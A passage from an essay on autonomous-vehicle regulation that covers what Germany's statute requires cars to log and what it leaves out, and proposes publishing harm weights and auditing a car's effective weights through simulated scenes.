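The German statute requires the vehicle's keeper to store data about events such as accidents, near-accidents and unplanned swerves. According to the Library of Congress, the list includes position, speed, acceleration, software status and which safety systems were active. Authorities may collect these data when needed to monitor safety. The list doesn't explicitly include how the car classified each object, the confidence of each classification or how the car weighted the possible harms. This omission is important because the changing labels for the pedestrian in the Uber crash were central to explaining why the car failed to stop.

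In its own rules, the Commission goes further and asks for public guidance on how to program the vehicles, reviewed by an independent body. For this review to be useful, companies should publish their severity estimates and priority weights separately. They should also report injuries and near-collisions for each group of road users, along with the distance driven and the software version. A chatbot company could publish the thresholds at which it shows a hotline number or alerts a parent, with estimates of how many people each threshold misses or wrongly flags.

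Published weights may not match how a car behaves, because a training weight can lose its effect and a poorly calibrated detector can cancel out a cautious threshold. An auditor could measure the effective weight by running the car through simulated scenes that differ only in who bears the risk. Suppose the car moves over for a cyclist when this takes 2 units of risk off the cyclist and adds 3 to its occupants, but stays put when the same move would add 5. If delay and comfort are the same in both scenes, the car's effective weight on the cyclist's injury is between 1.5 and 2.5 times its weight on an occupant's. The company wouldn't have to reveal its code, and the auditor could repeat the test after every update.
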